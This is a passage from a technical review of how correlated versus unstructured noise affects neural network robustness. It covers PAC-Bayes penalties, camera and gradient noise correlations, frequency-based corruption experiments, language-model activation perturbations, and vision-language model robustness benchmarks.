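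- They approximate that Hessian, which is too large to store, by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, a compact way of writing every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. One matrix holds the average products of the activations entering the layer, and the other describes how the loss curves as the layer's outputs change.
- They keep only the activation matrix, invert it and rescale its diagonal to 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of the result, computed on clean and on attacked inputs.
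- To save time, they apply the penalty only to the last layer.

The final penalty therefore acts on the activations entering the last layer. The entries it shrinks are partial correlations, except for their sign and the fact that the activations are not centred. Partial correlations measure how two activations vary together after accounting for all the others. They are sensible to regularize, but very different from the determinant of a correlation matrix for all the weights in the network. The Laplace approximation also gives weights unequal variances, which the theorem excludes and the rescaling discards.

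The use of both clean and attacked inputs depends on a doubtful assumption. Jin and colleagues model the weight noise as a weighted average of a part for clean data and a part for attacked data, and assume that the noise's correlation matrix is the same weighted average of the two parts' correlation matrices. Under this model, the assumption holds only if the two parts are identical or one of the weights is zero.

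### What the experiments found

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty changed the estimated correlations as intended, lowering the spectral norms of Rᶜ and Rʳ and raising the determinant of R. Jin and colleagues checked this on part of the weights with the Laplace approximation and with a separate method based on sampled weights.

The table shows accuracy for the same architecture and dataset when the adversary may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. PGD-20 is an attack with 20 gradient steps, and α is the strength of the penalty.

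| α | Clean test | PGD-20, training | PGD-20, test | Gap in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

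At α = 0.1, the setting in their main comparison, accuracy rises by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 1.2 under the stronger AutoAttack. At α = 0.3, which they use by default elsewhere, accuracy rises by 1.5 points under PGD-20 but falls by 0.6 under AutoAttack. Part of the improvement under PGD-20 may therefore come from the penalty making the network harder for that particular attack to fool, without making it more robust.

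The penalty also improved most of the stronger training methods that Jin and colleagues combined it with. Adding it to TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.6% to 49.5% on ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 54.1% on a larger WideResNet. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT-B) from 64.2% to 66.4%. But when the WideResNet was trained with both TRADES and AWP, which also perturbs the weights adversarially during training, adding the penalty lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%, even though PGD-20 accuracy rose by 1.5 points. In the 2022 paper, combining the penalty with another method, AVMixup, lowered accuracy from 39.7% to 39.3%. These two losses and the smallest gains may be due to chance. The 2022 paper reports only that the standard deviations over three runs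 were below 0.4 points, and neither loss is larger than that.

The theorem holds for every network, whether or not the penalty improves the network's accuracy, so accuracy gains do not test the bound. Jin and colleagues do not report the bound's value before and after adding the penalty. The gap between training and test accuracy is closer to what the theorem limits, and it shrinks from 9.6 points to 5.1 at α = 0.3. But a penalty can shrink the gap just by making the training data harder to fit. At α = 0.4, training accuracy falls by 3.9 points and test accuracy rises by 0.2, so nearly all of the reduction in the gap comes from a worse fit to the training data.

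The penalty may also change the weight norms, which the older bounds already include. Its effect on activations could also help for reasons unrelated to PAC-Bayes. Farnia and colleagues compared the spectral-norm term in their bound with measured generalization. A similar test here would compute the correlation terms and weight norms for many trained networks, then check whether both together predict the generalization gap better than the norms alone.

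## How gradients, attacks and natural noise are correlated in practice

For a given strength, correlated noise harms a linear classifier more when wᵀΣw is larger, so its effect depends on the noise covariance Σ and on the directions in which the classifier is sensitive, which are given by its weights w. Researchers have measured both in real systems, but usually separately.

### Camera noise

To isolate the effect of demosaicing, Guo and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to simulated sensor readings, filled in the missing colours with several algorithms and subtracted the clean image. The table gives correlations in the remaining error for four algorithms, ordered from simplest to most sophisticated. The last column is the variance of the error in brightness (the three colours added with equal weight), divided by the average variance of the error in a single colour.

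| Algorithm | Red, neighbouring pixels | Green, neighbouring pixels | Red and green, same pixel | Brightness variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| RI | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| MLRI | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| RCNN | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.7 |

For independent noise, the correlations would be 0 and the last column would be 1. RCNN removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels, but the errors in the three colour channels at each pixel are then almost perfectly correlated.

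These correlations are strong but short-range, which limits how much they can reduce a classifier's tolerance to noise. The variance along any pattern is at most the variance of one pixel times the sum of the absolute correlations over all displacements. The correlations that Guo and colleagues list extend two pixels in each direction, and their sum implies that brightness noise has at most about 5.4 times the variance of white noise with the same power. A linear classifier that relies on brightness would therefore tolerate about 2.3 times less noise at worst. By comparison, tolerance fell by a factor of 7 in the earlier example with 100 coordinates and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

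Real photographs show a similar pattern. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz used a filter only five pixels wide to closely match the noise correlations in SIDD, a dataset of noisy smartphone photographs with clean references. Without mixing between pixels, the error in spatial correlation was about seven times as large. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) finds little correlation in raw sensor readings, even between adjacent pixels, and attributes the correlation in processed images to demosaicing. According to *NM-FlowGAN*, the spatial correlation is consistent across cameras and sensitivity settings, while the distribution of noise at a single pixel varies. That distribution is skewed and heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian. When Song and Rodríguez Muñoz replaced their fitted distributions with Gaussians of the same mean and variance, the error in the distribution of noise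 values more than doubled.

Processing can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image*, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2019) measured the noise in images from one Sony camera by subtracting the average of 20 frames. The noise correlations between colours were at most 0.004 in the raw data, between −0.06 and −0.14 after conversion to PNG on a computer, and between 0.48 and 0.54 in the camera's own JPEG files.

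If the noise has equal variance in all three colours and correlation r between every pair, the variance in brightness is 1 + 2r times what it would be under independent noise, and the variance in the differences between colours is 1 − r times what it would be. At r = 0.5, as in the JPEG files, the variance doubles for a classifier that relies on brightness and halves for one that relies on colour differences. At r = −0.1, it falls by 20% for the first classifier and rises by 10% for the second. The correlation alone therefore does not show whether a classifier will make more errors.

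### Gradients of image classifiers

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of w near a given image. In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) computed gradients for 100 MNIST digits with a LeNet-like network and for 50 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. They plotted the correlations between gradient entries up to four pixels apart in each direction, and described the correlations between nearby entries as substantial in both cases. They used these correlations to make attacks that need fewer queries when the attacker cannot see inside the model.

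The parameters that Sahu and colleagues fitted for MNIST imply a correlation between nearby gradient entries, although they do not state a coefficient. Their model describes the inverse of the gradient covariance with one number for the matrix diagonal, one for adjacent pixels and one for diagonally neighbouring pixels. Inverting this matrix gives a correlation of about 0.37 between adjacent entries and 0.15 between entries two pixels apart. These values are only a rough guide, because the fit used five images and the described procedure estimates gradients from random directions, which should have hidden most of the correlation. The implementation may have differed from the description.

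To combine these figures with the demosaicing results, suppose that the correlations of the noise and of the gradients g both depend only on the displacement between pixels. Then, ignoring image edges, the average of gᵀΣg divided by its value for white noise of the same power is the sum over all displacements of the noise correlation times the gradient correlation. Zero displacement contributes 1. With a noise correlation of 0.4, close to the value for red after HA demosaicing, and a gradient correlation of 0.37, the four nearest neighbours add 4 × 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.6.

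The noise then has 60% more variance along the gradient, which reduces the amount of noise a classifier tolerates by about a fifth. Accounting for more distant pixels would change the estimate somewhat. It also combines camera noise with gradients from a digit classifier, so it gives only a plausible size for the effect.

### What attacks have in common

Most attacks follow the gradient, so their perturbations should have similar correlations. Roth, Lucchi and colleagues (2018) measured these correlations on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*. They gave a convolutional network standard training and attacked it on every test image with three methods: FGSM, which takes one step using the sign of each gradient entry; PGD, which takes multiple steps; and DeepFool, which searches for a short path to the decision boundary. They then multiplied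 every pair of entries in each perturbation and averaged each pair's product over the test set.

The resulting covariances were large only between nearby pixels and decreased with distance much faster than the covariances of the images. FGSM and PGD gave almost identical matrices. Roth and colleagues conclude that current attacks disturb short-range correlations, and that ordinary networks give too much weight to fine local patterns and too little to patterns that span the image.

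The first conclusion describes the average perturbation well, but individual attacks can have long-range structure that the average doesn't show. Each attack is a single pattern over the whole image, and if the relation between two distant pixels changes sign from image to image, it cancels in the average. The second conclusion is therefore plausible, but the covariance matrix alone does not establish it.

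Roth and colleagues turned the measured covariance into a training penalty. Noise with covariance Σ changes the average log-probability of the correct label by about ½tr(ΣH), where H is the Hessian of that log-probability. H is the sum of two parts:

- The first is the Hessian of the probability itself, divided by the probability. It averages to zero over the data if the network's probabilities are correct, because the probabilities of all labels always add up to 1.
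- The second is −ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability.

Dropping the first part leaves a penalty of ½gᵀΣg, averaged over the training images and multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty reduces the network's sensitivity most in directions where Σ has high variance. If Σ is the identity, the penalty becomes a gradient-norm penalty, which treats all directions alike. The dropped part may matter during training, when the network's probabilities are still wrong.

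To estimate Σ, the method attacks each batch of training images and keeps a running average of the covariance. For images, it stores one value for each distance between pixels instead of the full matrix.

The structured penalty's largest reported gain is on random noise with long-range correlations. Roth and colleagues drew Gaussian noise whose correlation within a colour channel falls off with distance r as exp(−r/ζ). They tried 100 draws on each CIFAR-10 test image and scored the network on the worst one. With ζ around 16 pixels, half the width of an image, the structured penalty gave over 25% higher accuracy than the gradient-norm penalty. On noise with the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, the structured penalty reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for training on long-range noise, 48.7% for the gradient-norm penalty and 46.5% for ordinary training.

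In these tests, the structured penalty seems to have used the covariance of the test noise. Roth and colleagues explain that its accuracy approaches that of the gradient-norm penalty as ζ shrinks, because the noise covariance approaches the identity. That explanation makes most sense if the penalty uses the same matrix. If so, the gain is evidence that knowing the noise covariance in advance helps, but not that a covariance estimated from attacks protects against long-range noise.

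The structured penalty protected against attacks no better than the simpler one. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD, an attack that uses the network's own gradients. Roth and colleagues chose the penalty strengths to preserve accuracy on clean images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 32/255 | MNIST, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% | 11% | 25% | 1% |
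| Gradient-norm penalty | 37% | 11% | 89% | 9% |
| Structured penalty, four variants | 31–36% | 10–11% | 73–87% | 0–5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56% | 41% | 98% | 63% |

Both penalties helped against weak attacks but gave no protection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Roth and colleagues expected little difference between them here, because a short-range covariance is close to the identity. Both did much better against perturbations computed for an ordinary network. At 8/255, accuracy on these was 73% to 75% with the structured penalty and 75% with the gradient-norm penalty.

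Later evaluation of input-gradient regularization without a structured covariance shows a similar pattern. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) reports strong robustness to attacks transferred from other models and mixed results when the attacker targets the regularized network directly. There seems to be no independent test of the structured penalty.

### Whether sensitivity is the same for every image

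An average over many images is most useful if the network is sensitive to the same things in each image. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) examined whether it is in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*. For each image, they searched for the largest-volume box in which the network's predicted label provably stays the same, with a separate half-width for each pixel.

They then compared the 784 half-widths for every pair of MNIST test images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional. For an ordinary network, the average similarity was 0.977 and the lowest was 0.50. For an adversarially trained network, the average was 0.996 and the lowest was 0.91. Random lists with entries between 0 and 1 would average about 0.75.

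This random baseline makes the ordinary network's result look stronger than it is. Half-widths are positive, so if they are all nearly equal, their cosine similarity is close to 1 even when the images share no pattern. Half-widths that varied independently by about 15% around a common mean would give 0.977. The ordinary network's half-widths may be nearly equal in this way, because allowing them to differ raised their geometric mean by only 13%. The adversarially trained network gives better evidence of a shared pattern. The geometric mean of its half-widths rose by a factor of 2.8, which requires them to be very unequal, yet they stayed nearly proportional across images.

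Liu and colleagues infer that the boundary's directions lie mostly in a small subspace. If so, one fixed noise covariance could be harmful or harmless for most images at once. But their boxes have sides parallel to the pixel axes, so the boxes can show only how sensitivity differs between pixels, not whether the network adds two pixels or subtracts one from the other. Tilted boxes could capture such relations, but they leave those to future work.

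### Inside language models

Researchers also perturb the internal activations of language models to learn which directions the models use. They usually perturb the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Its covariance can be far from spherical. Salfati (2026) reports in *Variance Is Not Importance* that 2 of GPT-2's 768 principal directions (the eigenvectors of the covariance) hold 90% of the variance after block 3.

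Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic and covariance-matched perturbations of equal length. To make each covariance-matched perturbation, they took the difference between two draws from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations, then rescaled it to the chosen length. Before rescaling, this difference is Gaussian noise with mean zero and twice that covariance. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, the covariance-matched perturbations of layer 6 changed the next-token probabilities more than the isotropic ones did.

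Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched perturbations, so the covariance seems to explain most of their advantage over isotropic noise. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel found a larger gap, but its perturbations pointed from the current activation towards another one and so subtracted part of the current activation, which is disruptive in itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also finds that GPT-2 is more sensitive to perturbations towards model-generated activations than to those in random directions.

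In other measurements, models were not especially sensitive in the directions where their activations varied most. Salfati added noise along each principal direction of GPT-2's activations, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length, and found roughly the same sensitivity in all 768. In the larger model Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best predicted the final block's output overlapped by 4%, close to the 3% or so expected by chance for two random subspaces of this size in 4,096 dimensions.

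*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports angles of 84 to 86 degrees between a model's prediction direction and the main axes of variance. By contrast, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) holds the activation's length and the strength of a target concept fixed and concludes that the most important remaining directions align with high-variance structure.

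Differences in perturbation size may explain part of the disagreement. Models resist small changes to their activations and respond much more once a change is large enough. Lee and Heimersheim used perturbations of length up to 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations. Salfati's noise was far smaller. Lee and Heimersheim also did not test uncorrelated noise with the same variances as the activations, so their result does not show how much of the effect comes from correlation and how much from unequal variances.

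Even the full covariance may not determine how a model responds. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards chosen directions and recorded the angle at which later activations changed by a set amount. By one measure, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. They then mixed pairs of directions. If the response is quadratic, as covariance-based analyses assume, the angles for different mixtures trace an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

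Random and principal directions gave an exponent of about 2. Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth gave about 2.3 across six models, so a perturbation along one concept had more effect than an equally large mixture of two. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be only about 5% larger than a perturbation along either one to have the same effect. If the same rule held for 100 such directions, the mixture would have to be 35% larger, so a quadratic approximation could noticeably overstate the effect of noise that spreads over many concepts.

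## Experiments that test models on structured and unstructured noise of equal size

The simplest way to test whether structure matters is to add structured and unstructured noise of equal size separately to the same images and count the errors. Researchers have run several versions of this test on image classifiers and found that many patterns caused far more errors than unstructured noise, but some caused fewer. The results also depended on how the network was trained.

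### Textures from computer graphics

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) uses patterns from computer graphics, where short algorithms called procedural noise functions generate natural-looking textures. One pattern is Perlin noise, which interpolates between random gradients on a grid, passed through a sine function to give it distinct bands. The other is Gabor noise, which adds up copies of a small striped patch at random positions.

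No perturbation could change any pixel value by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. The unstructured noise raised or lowered every value by exactly 16, with random signs. Co and colleagues applied 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 draws of unstructured noise to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each perturbation they computed the universal evasion rate, the share of photographs that the network misclassifies. The table shows how this rate varied between perturbations for one network, Inception v3.

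| Noise | Minimum | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 26.0% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 39.9% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 47.2% | 57.7% | 63.7% | 73.2% |

These rates include the 22.3% of photographs that Inception v3 gets wrong without added noise. The median draw of unstructured noise therefore adds about 5 percentage points of error, the median Gabor pattern 27 and the median Perlin pattern 35.

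Different draws of unstructured noise have nearly the same effect, while the patterns range from harmless to very harmful. For Gabor noise, the distribution of evasion rates has two peaks, most clearly on the two Inception ResNet v2 networks, so one large group of patterns does much more damage than another. The wavelength of the stripes explains much of the difference. Broader stripes do more harm, and the correlation between wavelength and evasion rate is at least 0.52 on every network and reaches 0.90 on the adversarially trained one. For Perlin noise, thinner bands do more harm to the networks without adversarial training.

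Some photographs are misclassified under most noise patterns and others under almost none. The photographs sensitive to structured noise are mostly the same ones that are sensitive to unstructured noise. The next table gives the share of photographs that at least one noise draw caused each network to misclassify.

| Noise | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
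|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 25.9% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Random signs | 57.1% | 55.7% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Gabor | 97.7% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin | 98.3% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 79.4% |

The gap is wide even though the unstructured noise had ten times as many draws.

Perlin and Gabor patterns are correlated, but they are not draws from a Gaussian with a fixed covariance. Each pattern has its own random parameters, and the sine function applied to the Perlin noise and a similar normalization of the Gabor noise push values towards the extremes. The noise formulas give one value per position, so the three colours presumably rise and fall together, whereas the unstructured noise treats each colour separately. The experiment therefore combines spatial correlation, colour correlation and a non-Gaussian distribution, and we cannot tell from it how much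 each contributes.

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, repeated the test with two other textures on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Simplex noise resembles Perlin noise but lacks its directional artefacts, and Worley noise shades each pixel by its distance from randomly placed points. With pixel changes limited to about 12 on the 0–255 scale, Simplex noise produced error rates of 49% to 51% on Inception v3, and Worley noise produced 59% to 63%. A network designed by automated search had the lowest error rates, at 35% to 42%. The damage therefore does not depend on one texture generator, although Worley noise may also shift an image's average brightness.

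### One frequency at a time

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from a uniform change in brightness through broad stripes to a fine checkerboard. It gives a more systematic way to vary the structure of noise. Let u₁, u₂, … be these waves, each scaled to length 1, and build noise by giving every wave an independent Gaussian strength with variance sₖ². The covariance of the noise is

Σ = Σₖ sₖ² uₖuₖᵀ.

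If all the variances are equal, this is s²I, or white noise. If they differ, and the sine and cosine waves at each frequency have the same variance, two pixels separated by a displacement r have covariance

(1/d) Σₖ sₖ² cos(2πk·r/n),

where n is the side of the image in pixels, d = n² and the sum runs over all frequencies k. At r = 0 the cosine is 1, so every pixel has the same variance, the average of the sₖ². At other displacements the terms cancel completely only when the spectrum is flat. Noise whose strength depends on frequency is therefore correlated noise with equal variances. With only two pixels, one wave brightens both and the other brightens one while darkening the other. Giving these waves variances of 1.8 and 0.2 produces the tilted ellipse.

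Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to images, with a random sign, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. This is rank-one noise, so the "heat map" of error rates shows how sensitive a network is to noise in each wave's direction. They fixed the ℓ2 length of the wave in each colour channel at 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet.

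The CIFAR-10 experiment compared three versions of a Wide ResNet: one trained normally, one adversarially, and one with white noise of standard deviation up to 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest. White-noise training had the same effect on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Some waves reduced a network's accuracy on ImageNet to below 30%.

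In a second test, Yin and colleagues used random noise containing many waves. They drew white Gaussian noise for each colour channel, kept only a band of frequencies, and rescaled the result to length 8. When they kept only the lowest 3 × 3 block of frequencies, which gives adjacent pixels a correlation of about 0.99, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the other networks. When they kept high frequencies instead, it did far worse than both.

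This comparison is cleaner than the one with procedural textures because the noises differ only in their correlations. Apart from the rescaling, they are all Gaussian, with the same length and equal variances within each channel. The result shows that correlated noise is not always more harmful than white noise. Very smooth noise is among the least harmful kinds for a normally trained network, and changing the training can reverse the order.

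Adversarial training also shifted adversarial perturbations toward low frequencies. Perturbations against the normally trained network had a roughly flat spectrum, which fits the short-range correlations that Roth and colleagues measured. Those against the adversarially trained network had most of their strength at low frequencies, as natural images do. Yin and colleagues conclude that filtering out high frequencies should not be expected to stop attacks, because an adversary can search the remaining frequencies.

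### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

Most evidence on whether robustness to white noise carries over to other corruptions comes from two benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They apply about 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to test images, each at five severity levels. Yin and colleagues found that fog and reduced contrast change mostly low frequencies, while noise has relatively more effect on high ones.

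Training with white noise raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 83% but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast from 82% to 57%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy to 73% on fog and 77% on contrast. The trade-off can also occur without noise during training. Putting a blurring filter in front of the network raised accuracy on blur and most noise but lowered it to 82% on fog and 69% on contrast.

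Fog and contrast changes provide only indirect evidence about correlated Gaussian noise. Both depend on the image, and a contrast change weakens the signal that the classifier needs, whereas added noise does not. Two disturbances with the same spectrum are therefore not necessarily equivalent. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise with the average spectrum of fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%.

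In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with isotropic Gaussian noise and found that its robustness carried over to blur, weather and digital corruptions, which seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off. The table compares accuracy before and after white-noise training in the two studies. Its last column shows the average accuracy over all corruptions other than noise.

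| White-noise training | Fog | Contrast | Defocus blur | All but noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, σ up to 0.1 | 90% → 72% | 82% → 57% | 85% → 84% | 80.6% → 81.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, σ up to 0.4 | 57% → 47% | 44% → 36% | 50% → 53% | 53.5% → 53.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 46% → 44% | 39% → 39% | 39% → 47% | 42.3% → 47.1% |

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Rusak and colleagues tested 12 non-noise corruptions. The network gained nothing on brightness or contrast, lost 2 points on fog, and gained an average of almost 7 points on the other nine, with the largest gains on frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. White noise still helped mainly against corruptions that affect fine detail, but the network now lost much less at low frequencies.

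Several differences in training could explain the smaller losses:

- The strength of the noise matters a great deal. Rusak and colleagues tried a range of values and found the best results near σ = 0.5. They point out that an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found no transfer between corruptions, used far stronger noise.
- Half of the images in each of their training batches were clean. Yin and colleagues added noise to every image, as did *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which also found only a weak benefit.
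- They started from a network already trained on clean images. Training from scratch with noise gave them worse results.

The clean images and the pretrained start probably help the network keep using the details it already relied on. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 0.2 points, compared with 2 points for the network of Yin and colleagues. But neither study varies all of these factors separately, so their individual effects are unclear.

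The test images also differ. Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C, which is stored as JPEG files, while Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory. Two ordinary ResNet-50 networks had almost identical clean accuracy, but the one tested in memory scored 57% on fog and 45% on Gaussian noise, while the one tested on the files scored 46% and 29%. JPEG compression discards some fine detail in each block of pixels, so noise that was independent between pixels is no longer fully independent. Noise training also improved accuracy on JPEG artefacts from 53% to 62%, so some of the gain on other compressed images could come from greater robustness to compression.

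The scoring method can reverse a conclusion. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but made the benchmark's standard score, mean corruption error, 8% worse. That score divides the error on each corruption by a baseline network's error on it, then averages the results. A rise in the fog error from 10% to 27% therefore counts heavily, because the baseline had a low error on fog.

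For adversarial training, Rusak and colleagues found even larger losses than Yin and colleagues. A normally trained ResNet-152 reached 49% accuracy on fog and 43% on contrast, while an adversarially trained version with an added denoising layer reached 5% and 9%. Robustness inside the ℓ∞ box used in training therefore did not extend to these smooth disturbances. The adversarially trained network was also no more accurate on Gaussian noise than the normally trained one.

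### Avoiding the trade-off

One way to keep fine detail available to the network is to add noise to only part of each image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) does this by adding white noise inside a randomly placed square. The table gives mean corruption error, excluding the noise corruptions, relative to ordinary training.

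| Training | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, relative error | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.000 | 76.4% | 1.000 |
| Noise on the whole image | 94.1% | 0.995 | 75.6% | 0.991 |
| Noise on a patch | 96.6% | 0.858 | 76.0% | 0.969 |

The ImageNet figures are for ResNet-50 with corruptions applied in memory. The reductions in non-noise error relative to ordinary training were about the same on the JPEG version, at 1.2% for whole-image noise and 3.5% for patches, so compression probably explains little of the larger gain that Rusak and colleagues found. Noise strength may explain more, because Lopes and colleagues chose settings that kept clean accuracy above a threshold, which tends to rule out strong noise on the whole image.

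Patch Gaussian adds uncorrelated noise to a randomly placed square of the image. For a given square, the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix, with positive variance for pixels inside the square and zero variance for those outside. The covariance between any two pixels is also zero when averaged over random positions, although their noise is not independent, because nearby pixels tend to be noisy in the same images. The advantage of Patch Gaussian over whole-image noise is therefore evidence about the effect of where noise is added, not the effect of correlation.

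Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, vary the noise strength instead, drawing σ at random for each example. They penalize differences between the network's predictions on clean and noisy copies. They report gains against noise, weather, blur and digital corruptions, and argue that training at a fixed σ handles contrast and fog poorly. Rusak and colleagues found that a single well-chosen σ did better on non-noise corruptions than a mixture. The methods also differ in other ways, so these results don't settle whether a fixed or varied σ works better.

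In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) accept the trade-off and train two networks. One specializes in high-frequency corruptions, using noise, blur and a penalty on rapid changes within the first layer's outputs. The other trains on contrast changes and specializes in low-frequency corruptions. Averaging their predictions improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, the penalty alone lowered the average corruption error from 40.9% to 35.9%, but it raised the clean error from 11.8% to 14.8% and worsened results on brightness, contrast and fog.

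### Test noises with other spectra

A method can also do well on a benchmark because its training images happen to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. To check this, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built a second benchmark for each dataset from ten corruptions that look unlike the originals to a trained network. Several are noises with different spectra. Blue noise has most of its power at high frequencies, and brown noise has most of it at low ones. (The blue-noise corruption consists of scattered dark pixels, so it isn't Gaussian.)

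On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian training cut the error under blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0% but raised it under brown noise from 27.2% to 30.1%. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ANT is Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns to generate harmful noise. The last row gives results for a combination of two methods that apply many different image transformations.

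| Training | Blue | Single frequency | Plasma | Brown | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 34.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 60.3% | 76.7% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 34.6% |
| ANT | 35.8% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 34.9% | 48.0% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 30.6% |

Both kinds of noise training helped against blue noise and a single frequency but slightly increased errors under plasma and brown noise, which are smoother. This pattern matches the Fourier results and occurred even though this version of ANT can learn correlations across 3 × 3 pixels. The varied transformations improved results on all five.

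The average gains shrank as a result. Patch Gaussian lowered the average error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C, from 58.1% to 49.3%, but by only 1.1 points on the new benchmark, from 57.7% to 56.6%. Mintun and colleagues also found that a network had lower error on 12 of the 15 original CIFAR-10 corruptions when at least some of its training images closely resembled the corruption, and even a small share of such images could be enough. Good performance on white noise is therefore weak evidence of good performance on noise with a very different spectrum.

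### Newer vision-language models

These experiments mostly used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. Vision-language models train on much larger and more varied image collections. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain similar images, but less robust to noise, blur and snow. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes newer benchmarks, including one with 14 corruptions in which robustness was only weakly related to accuracy. It also describes a study of 84 CLIP models in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the image encoder's design.

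Structured changes can still mislead such models. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) made subtle changes to selected frequencies in images shown to five models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and BLIP families. High-frequency changes altered the models' judgments of whether an image was real or generated, and mid-frequency changes made captions less informative. But the method repeatedly queries the model and keeps the change that shifts its answer most, so it measures what an adversary can find within a frequency band, not how often random noise in that band causes an error. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) reports that vision-language models are also vulnerable to wrinkle-like deformations. These move parts of the image instead of adding noise to it, so a noise covariance does not describe them naturally.

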